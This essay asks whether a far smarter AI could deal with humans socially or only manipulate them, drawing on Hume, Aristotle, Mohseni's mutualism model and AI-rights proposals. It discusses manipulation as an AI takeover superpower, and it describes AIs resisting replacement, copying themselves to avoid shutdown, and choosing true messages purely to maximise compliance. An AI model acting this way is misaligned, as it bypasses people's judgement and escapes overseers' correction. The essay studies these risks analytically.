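# Do social skills still mean anything between humans and a far more intelligent agent?

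## What the question is and where it comes from

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that is "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". This definition, still in use, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which names scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those fields.

A scientific theory works or fails regardless of who proposed it, but social skill is skill at dealing with someone else, and it may not be the same skill when the other party is far less intelligent. Some people think social skill makes sense only among rough equals, and that a mind far above the human level would be left only with manipulation when dealing with humans.

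The answer would help people know what to expect from such a mind, for instance whether they could bargain with it or befriend it. It also matters for catastrophic risk, because influencing people is one way an AI could gain power. That would be dangerous if the AI were poorly aligned, meaning that its goals did not match the interests of the humans it affects.

Bostrom did not define social skills, but the rest of his definition of superintelligence hints at what he meant. He left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, so the skills must be a kind of competence that does not require fellow feeling. He also denied that companies or the scientific community qualify as superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain. For example, he wrote, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". So the ability to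 talk with a person was part of the idea from early on.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* used darker vocabulary. Katja Grace ran a weekly reading group on the book at LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Her summary of the sixth chapter, *Superintelligence 8* (2014), lists six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world: social manipulation, intelligence amplification, strategizing, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it wants. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI that out-argued every living diplomat would still fall short, because it would have to beat the world's governments, advertisers, churches and political parties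 combined.

A short version of the objection appears in the discussion under Grace's summary. One participant could not imagine what social manipulation at that level would look like. Others suggested political orators, characters from novels and the British stage mentalist Derren Brown, though someone pointed out that Brown does magic tricks. A commenter then proposed a more mechanical process, in which the AI would go through a reasonable amount of information about a person, probably internet activity and possibly surveillance video, and work out what, if anything, it could say to make that person comply. Another commenter replied that this meant finding someone's pain and pleasure points and pressing on them, and that there was "nothing social about that".

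The commenter was objecting to a method, and the size of the gap did not come into it. A blackmailer of average intelligence presses on pain points too. The longer argument, which brings in the gap, is a reconstruction and has no single author. It goes roughly like this:

- Dealing with someone socially involves give and take. Each side can follow the other's reasons, answer them, refuse, and now and then surprise the other.
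- Give and take of this kind needs rough equality in intelligence. This is the parity claim.
- As the gap widens, the smarter side gets better at predicting how the other will respond to each thing it might say, while the weaker side loses track of what the smarter one is doing and why.
- Eventually the smarter side is just choosing whichever words produce the behaviour it wants, much as an owner gets a cat into a carrier with a treat and a closed door. Across a large enough gap, then, all social interaction is manipulation by the smarter side. This is the manipulation claim.

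If the argument works, "superhuman social skills" is a misnomer, and Bostrom's later phrase is accurate once the word "social" is removed. The argument's weakest step looks like the one from predicting someone to manipulating them, since people who know each other well predict each other all the time without manipulating each other.

### Terms

Social skill, in the broad sense, is the ability to understand other agents and deal with them successfully, whether by cooperation, persuasion or deceit. A manager who gets two feuding departments to share a budget is using it. It draws on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict what they will do. Suppose a woman leaves her keys in a drawer and her brother moves them to the hall while she is out. Anyone with a theory of mind expects her to look in the drawer.

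Persuasion is changing someone's beliefs or choices through communication. A neighbour who talks you out of a picnic by showing you the weather forecast has persuaded you. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing, exploiting or corrupting a person's judgement, as when a car dealer invents a rival buyer so that the customer signs before thinking. Philosophers disagree about whether its essential feature is trickery, pressure or the bypassing of reason. Persuasion may or may not be manipulative, and both the neighbour and the dealer are persuading someone.

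Under the broad definition, a superb manipulator is socially skilled, so Bostrom's usage is correct. The commenter who saw nothing social in pressing on pain points was using a narrower sense, in which dealing with someone socially means treating them as a participant in the exchange. No experiment could show that either sense is the right one, but the narrower one captures something people care about. A man who finds out that an old friend has been manipulating him for years will probably feel that he never had the friendship, however skillfully the friend did it.

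### What an intelligence gap could consist of

An intelligence gap is a large difference between two agents in their ability to predict, plan and solve problems across most domains. When one agent is human, "the far smarter agent" refers to the other, more capable one. An agent can be smarter in quite different ways, and some of these matter more than others in dealing with people.

*Superintelligence 5* (2014), Grace's summary of an earlier chapter, distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. The summary also lists hardware advantages, including components that run about ten million times faster than neurons. Component speed does not translate directly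 into speed of thought, but even a modest speedup in thought would change a conversation. If a system thought a thousand times faster than its human partner, a three-second pause would allow it the equivalent of fifty minutes of deliberation.

A system that never forgets can draw on every earlier conversation with a person. If it can also copy itself and the copies can share what they remember, all of them can learn within a day from an argument that failed on one person. Human canvassers pool their experience too, but slowly, and they lose much of it. Breadth also helps, because an agent that knows medicine, contract law and the slang of a particular town can talk with many more people in terms familiar to them. Grace remarks that it is not obvious how one would multiply quality by a given factor, which makes "a thousand times smarter" less precise than "a thousand times faster".

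The manipulation claim depends most on accurate prediction, which is also the advantage that extra computing power improves least reliably. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reports an objection from Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016) that the complexity of the environment limits what anyone can predict, and therefore limits intelligence. Lawrence gives the example of time series forecasting, where uncertainty grows quickly as one looks further ahead, until things become "too misty to compute any more". *The Power of Intelligence* makes the compatible point that even a mind with arbitrarily large amounts of computation, memory and bandwidth would have to obey the laws of physics.

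How far this protects people depends on how far ahead the smarter agent needs to predict. It may be impossible for anyone to forecast what a stranger will believe in five years. But in a conversation the agent sees a reaction after every sentence and can adjust, so short-range predictions that are only somewhat better than chance can be enough. The limits on forecasting probably constrain large plans that depend on thousands of people more than they constrain an attempt to persuade one person.

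### Why there may be no single scale

Talk of a gap in intelligence assumes that minds can be ranked above or below each other. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that in general they cannot. They argue against what they call the linear model, which ranks frogs as smarter than nematodes, cats as smarter than frogs, and apes as smarter than cats, with humans further up and superintelligence next.

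They propose to treat intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are many possible goals and environments, and no uniquely correct way to sort and weight them, so two equally plausible formulas for scoring a system's overall performance could give very different results. They add that the abilities in question may not belong together. Responding to emotional cues and solving verbal puzzles both take intelligence, but it does not follow that both are expressions of one underlying quantity.

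On this view, AI is likely to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, with occasional mistakes that hardly any human would make. The authors caution against reading too much into such mistakes. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but optical illusions show that humans have blind spots too. They apply the same caution to successes, since a high score on an IQ test does not justify assuming broad ability elsewhere.

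The argument is persuasive against a universal ranking, but it does not rule out an intelligence gap. Suppose we score a human and an AI on each kind of task. If the AI scores higher on every one, it ranks higher overall however the tasks are weighted. The weighting matters only when each scores higher on some tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such mixed profiles are much more likely than an AI that leads on every task. They may well be right, but that is a forecast about how AI will develop, and it does not follow from the lack of a single scale.

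In dealing with people, an agent's overall intelligence matters less than a fairly short list of abilities, such as reading emotion, following what someone believes and finding words that a particular listener will accept. An AI could be far ahead in mathematics and mediocre at all of these, but Grace's summary of the chapter on superpowers raises the possibility that an AI with strong research skills would use them to build the social skills it lacked.

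### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that a far smarter agent's dealings with humans "would just be manipulation" may mean that such dealings are by definition not social, that the agent would choose to manipulate, or that its manipulation would succeed. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false.

A far smarter adviser might tell people only true things, give its reasons and leave the decision to them. If "social" implies parity by definition, this exchange is not social, even though the adviser never chose to manipulate anybody. Another agent might choose to manipulate an engineer by lying to get access to a server, and fail because the engineer checks the logs and refuses. A third might be able to talk almost anyone into almost anything but never do so, because its goals agree with theirs.

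The claims also call for different kinds of support. Whether the dealings count as social is a question about what "social" means. Whether the agent would choose manipulation depends on its goals, and therefore on how its developers made it. Whether manipulation would work is an empirical question, and the answer also depends on the people being manipulated. The risk that an AI gains power by influencing people is roughly the probability that it tries multiplied by the probability that it succeeds if it tries, so it doesn't depend on how "social" is defined.

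In *Raising an AI Teenager*, the philosopher Catherine Stinson criticises a well-known parable in which an AI ordered to make paperclips uses up the whole planet. She argues that if the AI did this by manipulating humans, it would have to motivate and coordinate a workforce and prevent sabotage, which would take social and emotional intelligence and a continuous stream of data about people. People who behaved unpredictably could become invisible to it, and a group whose language it did not understand could use that language as a code to plan an uprising. These are reasons to doubt that the manipulation would succeed, but they don't address the AI's intentions. The need for data applies generally, while the argument from language is weaker because an unknown language protects only those who speak it, and only until the system learns it.

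Stinson also finds it puzzling that a machine that can talk humans into murderous plans should fail to grasp that nobody meant the paperclip order as an ultimate goal. But the machine in the parable could understand this and still pursue paperclips, just as a swindler knows that his victim wants to keep her savings and takes them anyway. Theory of mind gives an agent knowledge of what people want, but whether the agent uses that knowledge for their benefit is a question of alignment.

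The manipulation claim fits none of the three neatly. If all interaction across a large gap in intelligence is manipulation, whatever the smarter side intends, then even an honest adviser is a manipulator, and choice plays no part. The word also becomes less alarming, since people usually fear a manipulator's bad intent. The claim supports a warning about catastrophe only if one adds that the agent's goals are harmful and its influence is large.

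### Skill in both directions

Bostrom's definition concerns the AI's skill with people, but the question also covers how well people can work out what the AI is after, tell it what they want, and notice when it misleads them. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer sets aside the much-studied worry that a superintelligent AI might not want to follow human instructions, and argues that humans would struggle to give it sensible ones.

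Part of the difficulty may be that human theory of mind developed among other humans. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, in which human observers never gain access to the inner organisation of the intelligence they study, and uses it to raise the possibility that another mind could differ from ours both in what it knows and in the distinctions it uses to organise that knowledge. Someone who predicts such a mind by assuming it has ordinary human beliefs and desires may be wrong from the start. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly suspect that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily people will miss what it is up to.

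One of the two skills can improve without the other. Language models learn from an enormous written record of how humans think and behave, and people have no comparable record of a new AI system. But developers can run the same conversation with a system a thousand times and look at its internal workings, which nobody can do with a person. If those methods turn out to be weak, the AI will read people much better than they read it, and according to the parity claim, nothing social is going on in such a lopsided situation.

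## The view that social life requires rough equality

The parity claim is much older than AI. In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagines a species that lives among humans and can reason, but is so much weaker in body and mind that it cannot resist us or make us feel its resentment, however badly we provoke it. Hume thinks the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they could keep nothing that we wanted. Our dealings with them "could not be called society, which supposes a degree of equality", because we would only command and they would only obey.

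This follows from Hume's view of what justice is for. He describes situations in which rules about property would be pointless. If nature supplied everything anyone could want, nobody would bother to call an object his own. If everyone cared about his neighbours as much as about himself, nobody would need promises or boundary stones. After a shipwreck, people grab whatever might save them, because respecting property no longer protects anyone. Ordinary life lies between these extremes, and each of us benefits from restraint provided that the others show it too. We gain nothing from restraint towards creatures that cannot retaliate, so the rules never develop between us and them.

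Hume describes the creatures as weak in both mind and body, but his conclusion rests on their inability to resist. His examples support this. He says that humans hold this position over animals, and that Europeans were tempted to think they held it over the peoples he calls Indians, and treated them without justice or even humanity. He also says that men in many nations reduce women to something like slavery. The victims in the last two cases were as intelligent as the people who mistreated them but lacked the power to resist.

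Hume thinks that men, when united, have enough bodily force to maintain a tyranny over women, but that women commonly break up the men's alliance through "insinuation, address, and charms" and come to share in the rights of society. This makes it harder to use Hume to support the parity claim, because the weaker party gains a degree of equality by using social skill on the stronger one. Presumably this works because the two sides understand each other well, and a defender of the parity claim can answer that an intelligence gap removes that understanding.

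Hume also imagines humans who are each entirely self-sufficient, and he thinks such a being would be as incapable of "social discourse and conversation" as of justice, because it needs nobody and not because of any defect in its mind. Yet in his earlier picture of natural abundance, people who have everything they need spend their days in conversation, mirth and friendship. The difference seems to be that they still enjoy company. So a need for company may be enough for social life, and whether a far smarter agent would have that need depends on how its developers made it.

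Aristotle raised a similar question about friendship. In *Of friendship between unequal persons and its rule of proportion*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (VIII.7), he allows that a parent and child, or a ruler and subject, can be friends if the better of the two receives more love than he gives, which creates a sort of equality. This stops working when the two are very far apart in virtue, wealth or anything else. People of low standing don't expect to be friends with the wisest people in the state, and nobody expects to be friends with a god. Aristotle says that the limit can't be fixed exactly. Friendship can survive the loss of many things, but not the remoteness of a god. He even doubts that a man would wish his friend to become a god, because he would then lose the friend.

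Aristotle and Hume disagree about what a large inequality rules out first. Hume thinks it rules out justice but leaves kindness. Aristotle thinks it rules out friendship first, because friendship depends more on plain equality, while "equal" in matters of justice means mainly "in proportion to merit", which allows for large differences. He thinks trade is also possible between people who differ. In *Nicomachean Ethics Book 9* (Rackham's 1934 translation), a shoemaker and a weaver make different things but can trade fairly because money gives them a common measure. So someone who says that a far smarter agent could not deal with us socially should say whether it could not be our friend, could not owe us anything, or could not trade with us.

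### The argument in steps

Combining these two sources can give a stronger argument than either contains alone. In this argument, "social" has the narrow sense, in which both sides take part in the exchange.

1. Two agents deal with each other socially only if each one's reasons, claims and refusals constrain what the other does.
2. For this, each must be able to follow what the other says and does.
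3. Ignoring the other must also cost something, either because one needs what the other supplies or because the other can impose a penalty.
4. Across a large enough intelligence gap, the weaker side cannot follow the stronger one, has nothing that it needs, and cannot penalise it.
5. If the stronger side holds back anyway, out of kindness, it is giving a gift that it can withdraw at any time, and a gift is not a constraint.
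6. So across a large enough intelligence gap, no dealings are social.

Anyone who believes that care can replace equality will reject premise 5. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, for example, hopes for an AI that cares for humans as a mother cares for her baby. Premise 4 should be examined first, because it combines three kinds of equality that need not disappear together: mutual understanding, mutual need and mutual accountability.

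### Understanding, need and accountability

An intelligence gap directly impairs understanding, but mostly the weaker side's. The smarter side may understand the weaker one better as the gap grows. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, cite a 2024 study in which the language model GPT-4 matched or sometimes beat humans on most of the theory-of-mind tests it took. The weaker side, however, loses the ability to check the stronger side's reasoning. That loss matters, but a patient who knows little anatomy can still tell the surgeon where it hurts, ask about the risks and refuse the operation. Premise 2 is plausible if "follow" means something like this. If it means being able to reconstruct the other side's reasoning, the premise wrongly implies that most people have no social dealings with their doctors.

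How much an agent needs others depends much less on its intelligence. A Nobel laureate needs a plumber, and a brilliant prisoner needs the guard who brings his dinner. An AI would stop needing humans once it had substitutes for them, such as robots that could mine ore, build chips and repair power stations. A less impressive system with these substitutes might therefore stop needing humans while a brilliant one without them still depended on them.

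Salib and Goldstein also describe CICERO, an AI system that plays the strategy game Diplomacy better than the average human. It talks human players into alliances and later breaks them. Diplomacy players need allies for a while and then often do better without them, so how long an alliance lasts depends more on need than on how well the players understand each other.

Holding people to account requires noticing that they have broken the rules and then punishing them. Noticing depends partly on intelligence, since a cleverer cheat is harder to catch. Punishing depends on power, and a weak party can rely on the power of others. For example, a tenant who doesn't understand his lease can still take the landlord to court. An AI could in principle be far smarter than its operators and still be accountable to them as long as they could switch it off, though a system that expected to be switched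 off might try to copy itself elsewhere.

So the intelligence gap alone removes at most part of the understanding and some of the ability to detect cheating. The rest of premise 4 depends on the further claim that greater intelligence brings independence and power.

### Mohseni's model

That further claim is a central assumption in the model of Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. "Mutualism" is the biologists' word for a relationship that benefits both partners. Some people hope that humans and AI will go on needing each other, and that this will keep the relationship good for humans whatever the AI cares about. Mohseni argues against this hope from four premises:

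- **P1.** Mutualism lasts only while AI leaves humans with a better life than they had without it.
- **P2.** AI does this only if humans have enough leverage over it or it is sufficiently aligned with them.
- **P3.** As AI capability grows, humans lose that leverage.
- **P4.** The AI stays sufficiently aligned only as long as someone reliably sanctions misaligned variants.

P1 to P3 imply that mutualism comes to depend on alignment as capability grows. Adding P4 implies that it also comes to depend on sanctions. Leverage here means that the AI needs something humans supply, or that humans can penalize it.

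The argument relies on a distinction between two benchmarks. A party's *baseline* is how well it would do if it had never met the other side, which for humans means how well off they were before AI. Its *disagreement point* is how well it would do if bargaining broke down. Suppose a shopkeeper earns $100 a day until a gang moves into his street. The gang demands $30 a day and will otherwise do damage that leaves him with $50. It is rational for him to pay, since the $70 he keeps is more than his disagreement point of $50, but he is still well below his baseline of $100. In bargaining theory, each party gets at least its disagreement point, and Mohseni worries that for humans this could be much lower than what they had before AI.

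#### When exchange can work

In the model, humans get a share x of one unit of resources and the AI gets the rest. For his calculations, Mohseni sets the human payoff at 1 − e^(−sx), where s is the productivity of resources in human hands, so each extra bit of resources helps less than the one before. Before AI, humans have everything (x = 1) and s = 1, which gives a baseline of 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. Once AI has raised s, humans get back to this baseline when sx = 1, so they need a share of 1/s. If AI makes resources in human hands four times as productive, humans need a quarter of the total to be as well off as before.

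The AI has a goal of its own, and its capability, κ, is how much it achieves towards that goal per unit of resources. It is fully productive only if humans receive at least the share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If they receive less, its productivity drops to a fraction θ of the full amount. This fraction, the AI's *independence*, ranges from 0, where it can do nothing without humans, to 1, where it does not need them. Its *alignment*, α, is the weight it puts on the human payoff relative to its own goal.

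Now suppose that the AI does not care about humans, so α = 0. By taking everything and working alone it achieves κθ. By cooperating and leaving humans a share x, it achieves κ(1 − x). It does better by cooperating only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so the most it will give up is 1 − θ. Write h for the share that humans need to match their baseline and m for the share that sustains their labour and institutions. A deal that leaves both sides better off than their baselines exists exactly when

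θ < 1 − max(h, m).

If h is 0.25 and m is at most 0.25, exchange can work only when the AI's independence, θ, is below 0.75. At θ = 0.6, for example, humans could get a 0.3 share of the resources. The AI would then achieve 0.7κ, more than the 0.6κ it could achieve alone, and humans would get about 0.70, up from 0.63. At θ = 0.8, the AI would give up less than a fifth of the resources, and even a full fifth would leave humans at about 0.55, below where they started.

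Capability no longer appears in the condition. If the AI becomes a thousand times more capable but no more independent, it gains a thousand times more from cooperating and a thousand times more from working alone, so the limit on what it will give up stays the same. This matters for the parity claim because, in this model, a difference in ability rules out beneficial exchange only if it makes the AI more independent.

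#### Why a possible deal may not be enough

The condition guarantees only that a good deal exists. Which deal the parties reach depends on their bargaining power, and an AI with nearly all of it will give humans as little as it can. Suppose that independence is zero, so the AI needs humans completely, but that a share of 0.05 is enough to keep them working and they would lose half of their baseline if bargaining broke down. Under Mohseni's formula, humans then get about 0.32, half of what they had before AI. He also tried 16,384 combinations of parameter values. A deal good for both sides was possible in 62.3% of them, but when the AI did not care about humans, the parties reached one in only 36.8%. These figures depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities.

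The ability to do damage gives humans a second kind of leverage. If conflict would destroy a fraction γ of what the AI could produce with all the resources, the AI will accept leaving humans a share of up to 1 − θ + γ. At θ = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, that share is 0.3, enough for humans who need a quarter. At θ = 1, they would need to be able to destroy more than a quarter of the AI's potential output. Mohseni doesn't count a relationship that rests only on this threat as mutualism, because the AI would be better off without humans. By the six-step argument above, it might still be social, since the AI would have to take human refusals into account.

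Without leverage, humans depend on alignment. Mohseni proves that at θ = 1, the alignment α must be at least κh/(κh + 0.63). If h is a quarter, this is about 0.28 when κ is 1 and about 0.98 when κ is 100. The exact figures mean little because they depend on the units for the two payoffs, but the required alignment approaches 1 if the AI's use for more resources keeps growing relative to what humans need. Mohseni calls the assumption of such growth the premise of insatiable goals and grants that it could be false. For instance, if human productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability, the required alignment in his formula can stay well below 1.

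P4 comes from a model of competition among AI variants. Aligned variants leave humans a share of their resources, so misaligned variants have an advantage if keeping more resources helps a variant spread faster. Penalties cancel this advantage only if the chance of catching a misaligned variant, multiplied by the fraction of its resources it then loses, is at least as large as the share that aligned variants leave to humans. For example, if that share is a quarter and monitors catch half of the offenders, those caught must lose at least half of their resources. If the monitors are AIs from the same population, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread, and past a tipping point the misaligned variants take over.

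#### What the model supports

P1 is true by Mohseni's definition of mutualism. He proves P2 and P4 within his model, though P4 also requires the assumption that variants which keep more resources spread faster. P3 is an assumption. He assumes that the AI's independence and bargaining power rise with its capability, and that conflict becomes more harmful to humans and relatively less harmful to the AI. These assumptions seem plausible over the long run, especially if robots can take over the whole supply chain for computing. But the timing depends on factories and mines at least as much as on intelligence, and if new tasks for humans keep appearing, the AI's dependence on them may never end.

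Mohseni also treats humans as a single party in most of his results. When several identical groups can each supply what the AI needs, they undercut each other until each gets only its disagreement payoff. In one of his examples, an elite of a twentieth of the population controls the input the AI depends on. This elite stays above its baseline without any alignment until independence (θ) reaches about 0.92, while the rest of the population already needs an alignment of 0.81 at θ = 0.5. The two groups differ because he assumes that the rest have less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. So a few humans could keep dealing with a far smarter agent more or less as equals after everyone else no longer could.

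Some very unequal biological partners stay together, which seems to contradict this view. Mitochondria have lived inside other cells for a very long time, and farm animals depend on farmers. Mohseni answers that such relationships last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Neither kind of relationship is what people hope for when they say humans and AI will need each other.

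The model supports the parity claim less than it may seem to, because someone can do badly out of a social relationship and still be in one. The shopkeeper bargains with the gang and can haggle over the $30. Similarly, humans could fall below their baseline while still arguing with the AI about terms. The model does support premise 3, because it describes how a refusal loses its force when the other side needs nothing and fears nothing.

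### Law, trade and being left alone

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people worry too much about what AIs will value. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell and doesn't much care about the locals' values as long as they respect her property. Hanson argues that if robots keep the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves, humans could live comfortably on what they own, because the world would be so rich that even a modest income would buy a lot.

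This is a good reply to Hume. A frail pensioner can neither work nor fight, but we still consider her part of society. The law gives her a kind of equality she could not secure herself. If the robots rely for their own affairs on the same law that protects humans, taking human property might damage a legal system they need.

The comparison has problems, though. Working people protect pensioners partly because they expect to become pensioners, while no AI expects to become human. Hume's Europeans also kept their own laws while denying justice to others, so a shared law does not guarantee that the strong will keep sharing it. The abstract of *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a 2024 lecture at the University of Oxford, suggests that agents would have less reason to value law if they lacked the limitations that make it useful to people, which are limited information, a tendency to bias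 and difficulty coordinating in large numbers.

Mohseni objects that law needs an enforcer. Once humans have lost their leverage, the enforcer must be either another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about humans, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which he counts as a form of alignment. Promises don't easily solve this problem, because an agent whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it no longer has to. If a device could bind the agent to its promise, humans would do best to build that device early, while they can still halt the development of more independent AI.

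Salib and Goldstein want to change the law soon, and they start from a situation that looks like Hume's with the roles reversed. AI systems today are property. They own nothing, and their makers may alter or delete them at will. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. An AI that expects this and is able to resist has reason to do so or to escape, which gives humans a stronger reason to shut it down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does best by striking first whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

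They argue that a right not to be shut down would not solve the problem, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs grew more capable, and because it helps one side only at the expense of the other. They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Humans might then trade computing power for a cancer cure. No court could enforce a promise by the two sides not to destroy each other, because the victim of a breach might not survive to sue. But many small contracts would make continued peace worth more to both sides than a victory that ended trade.

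Trade also does not require humans to be better than AIs at anything. Suppose an AI does bookkeeping ten times as fast as a person but can earn $5,000 an hour from drug research. Ten hours of a person's bookkeeping would take the AI one hour, in which it could have earned $5,000, so it gains by hiring the person at anything under $500 an hour. Salib and Goldstein think this principle, called comparative advantage, could keep humans useful long after AIs have surpassed them at every valuable task. Mohseni accepts the principle but points out that it shows only that θ is below 1. Humans need their contribution to be worth more than the share they require to stay above their baseline, and comparative advantage does not guarantee that. The resources that keep the bookkeeper alive might also be worth more to the AI as computing power.

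Salib and Goldstein make an exception for "high-power" systems, which could reliably overpower humanity if they chose to. Such systems "may simply not need anything from humans". They add that even a superintelligent AI may fall outside this class because of comparative advantage. The exception depends on power and need rather than a particular level of intelligence. Their case against the parity claim is strong for less powerful systems, since parties with different abilities could still bargain, sue and refuse, but their view of high-power systems is quite close to Hume's.

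*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) supports legal rights for AIs whose goals differ from ours. Barnett argues that if the law let AIs own property and trade, even an AI that wanted only paperclips would do better by buying them than by stealing them, since theft and violence would expose it to imprisonment or deactivation. He is describing an AI of roughly human capability, and the threat of punishment would weaken if the AI became much better at avoiding capture. A commenter replied that the AI would do better still if it bought paperclips and also broke the law whenever the expected profit outweighed the risk of getting caught. The commenter added that human societies depend on most people's deep wish to fit in, which an AI might lack.

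Barnett also argues, as Mohseni reports it, that when the gap is larger, an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. Humans who want only to live comfortably may need few resources, and an AI with limited goals could leave them alone. Mohseni agrees that humans are no worse off if the AI can get all it wants without touching anything they have. But it could hurt them without a war, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. And if people also value being able to correct the AI, it must care about them enough to accept correction, not just leave them alone. Barnett's point has some force as an answer to the danger, but it does not help much against the parity claim, since an agent that leaves people alone is not having social dealings with them either.

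### Whether the strong owe the weak justice

Critics of Hume's starting point hold that the strong owe justice to the weak whether or not the weak can resist, and that weakness is one of the main reasons for having rules of justice. If a surgeon steals from a patient under anaesthetic, her act is unjust as well as unkind. A defender of Hume could reply that the patient will wake up and call the police, but Hume's account has difficulty explaining why the theft seems just as wrong if he will never wake and has no relatives to complain.

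If the critics are right, premise 5 is doubtful. It treats all restraint towards the powerless as a gift, but restraint can be owed to people who cannot enforce it, just as someone can owe a debt that nobody could collect. A far smarter agent that believed it owed humans justice would stop at a person's refusal because she had refused, even if it neither needed nor feared her. Her refusal would then constrain it, as premise 1 requires. Having a claim to such treatment does not make humans likely to receive it, and Hume's example of the Europeans suggests how easily the strong persuade themselves that they owe nothing. But whether humans would receive it is a question about the agent's goals. Without premise 5, the parity argument shows at most that humans could not force a far smarter agent to treat them as participants.

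## The view that a large gap turns social interaction into manipulation

According to the manipulation claim, a far smarter agent could respect people's refusals and still manipulate them whenever it spoke. If it could foresee how a listener would react to anything it might say, it would choose each sentence knowing what effect it would have, and it is hard to see how it could speak as if it didn't know.

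### Choosing words by their effects

The argument starts with an ordinary case, in which a man who wants to borrow his sister's car thinks about how to ask her. He can only guess roughly how she will react, so the outcome depends mostly on her. The argument then considers what happens as his guesses become more accurate.

Let M be the set of messages a speaker could send, and let p(m) be the probability that the listener does what the speaker wants after hearing message m. A speaker who cares only about compliance sends

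m* = argmax p(m), over all m in M,

which means whichever message has the highest p(m). The rule takes no account of whether the message is true or whether complying would be good for the listener. A speaker who refuses to lie removes the false messages from M, but can still choose among the true ones in the same way.

For example, imagine an AI that sells heat pumps and never lies. It can tell a homeowner that a pump costs $9,000 and would save her about $600 a year, which persuades 30% of people like her. It can also say that most houses on her street already have one, which persuades 55%, or that the subsidy ends on Friday, which persuades 70%. The AI mentions the deadline because that persuades the most people, and it would do the same if she planned to sell the house in the spring, long before the savings could cover the cost.

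The better an AI can predict a homeowner's reactions, the less the outcome is up to her. An AI that knew nothing about people would pick one of the three messages at random and sell to about 52% of homeowners. If it knew how well each message worked on average, it would use the best one and sell to 70%. If it knew how each individual would react, it could choose a message that works on that person. Assuming reactions to the three messages are independent, about 9% of homeowners (0.70 × 0.45 × 0.30) would refuse all three, and the AI could sell to the other 91%. About 12% (0.30 × 0.55 × 0.70) would buy after any of the three. The remaining 79% would buy after one message and refuse after another, so the AI determines their answer by choosing what to say. They would still feel that they had thought it over, and they would have heard nothing false.

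The independence assumption favours the AI. If everyone persuaded by the price would also be persuaded by hearing about the neighbours, and everyone persuaded by the neighbours would also be persuaded by hearing about Friday, then knowing individuals adds nothing and the AI is stuck at 70%. Real reactions probably fall between independence and complete overlap, since some people don't want a heat pump. But a speaker with many messages can persuade most people even if each message is weak. With twenty independent messages that each persuade only 10% of people, a perfect predictor would persuade 88%.

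The agent also doesn't need to rely on words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes Joel Rudinow's example of a man who wants to get into a psychiatric ward. He pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself, and the officer takes him to the hospital and asks the staff to admit him. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her to admit him anyway. The political scientist William Riker called this "structuring the world so you can win". An agent that could predict both institutions and people could get compliance even from people it had failed to fool.

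All this looks like manipulation because of how the speaker uses reasons. Claudia Mills, quoted in the Encyclopedia, writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it moves the person. A speaker who follows the rule above treats every reason this way, including the true and relevant ones.

An intelligence gap improves the speaker's knowledge of p(m), but the decision to maximise p(m) and ignore everything else comes from the speaker's goals. The speaker may not need to be more intelligent in general to know p(m). In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one commenter wondered whether a narrow AI could manipulate people that well, or whether doing so would require something close to general intelligence.

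### Strawson's two attitudes

Defenders of the manipulation claim can reply that the agent's predictions would soon influence its goals, because an agent that predicted people this well would stop seeing them as people to reason with. The philosopher P. F. Strawson described this kind of shift in *Freedom and Resentment* (1963).

Strawson begins with the fact that we care a great deal about other people's attitudes towards us. If a man steps on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he slipped while trying to help you or did it out of contempt, but the contempt makes you resent him in a way that the slip does not. Resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings are our responses to other people's attitudes, and Strawson calls them participant attitudes because we have them as people involved with one another.

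An excuse such as "He didn't know" gives you a reason not to resent an injury, but you can go on expecting goodwill from the person as before. "He's only a child" or "his mind has been systematically perverted" gives you a reason to stop holding him to ordinary expectations at all. You then tend towards what Strawson calls the objective attitude, in which you see a person as someone to manage, treat, train or perhaps avoid. This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. You may talk to someone you see in this way, and even negotiate with him, but you can at most pretend to reason with him.

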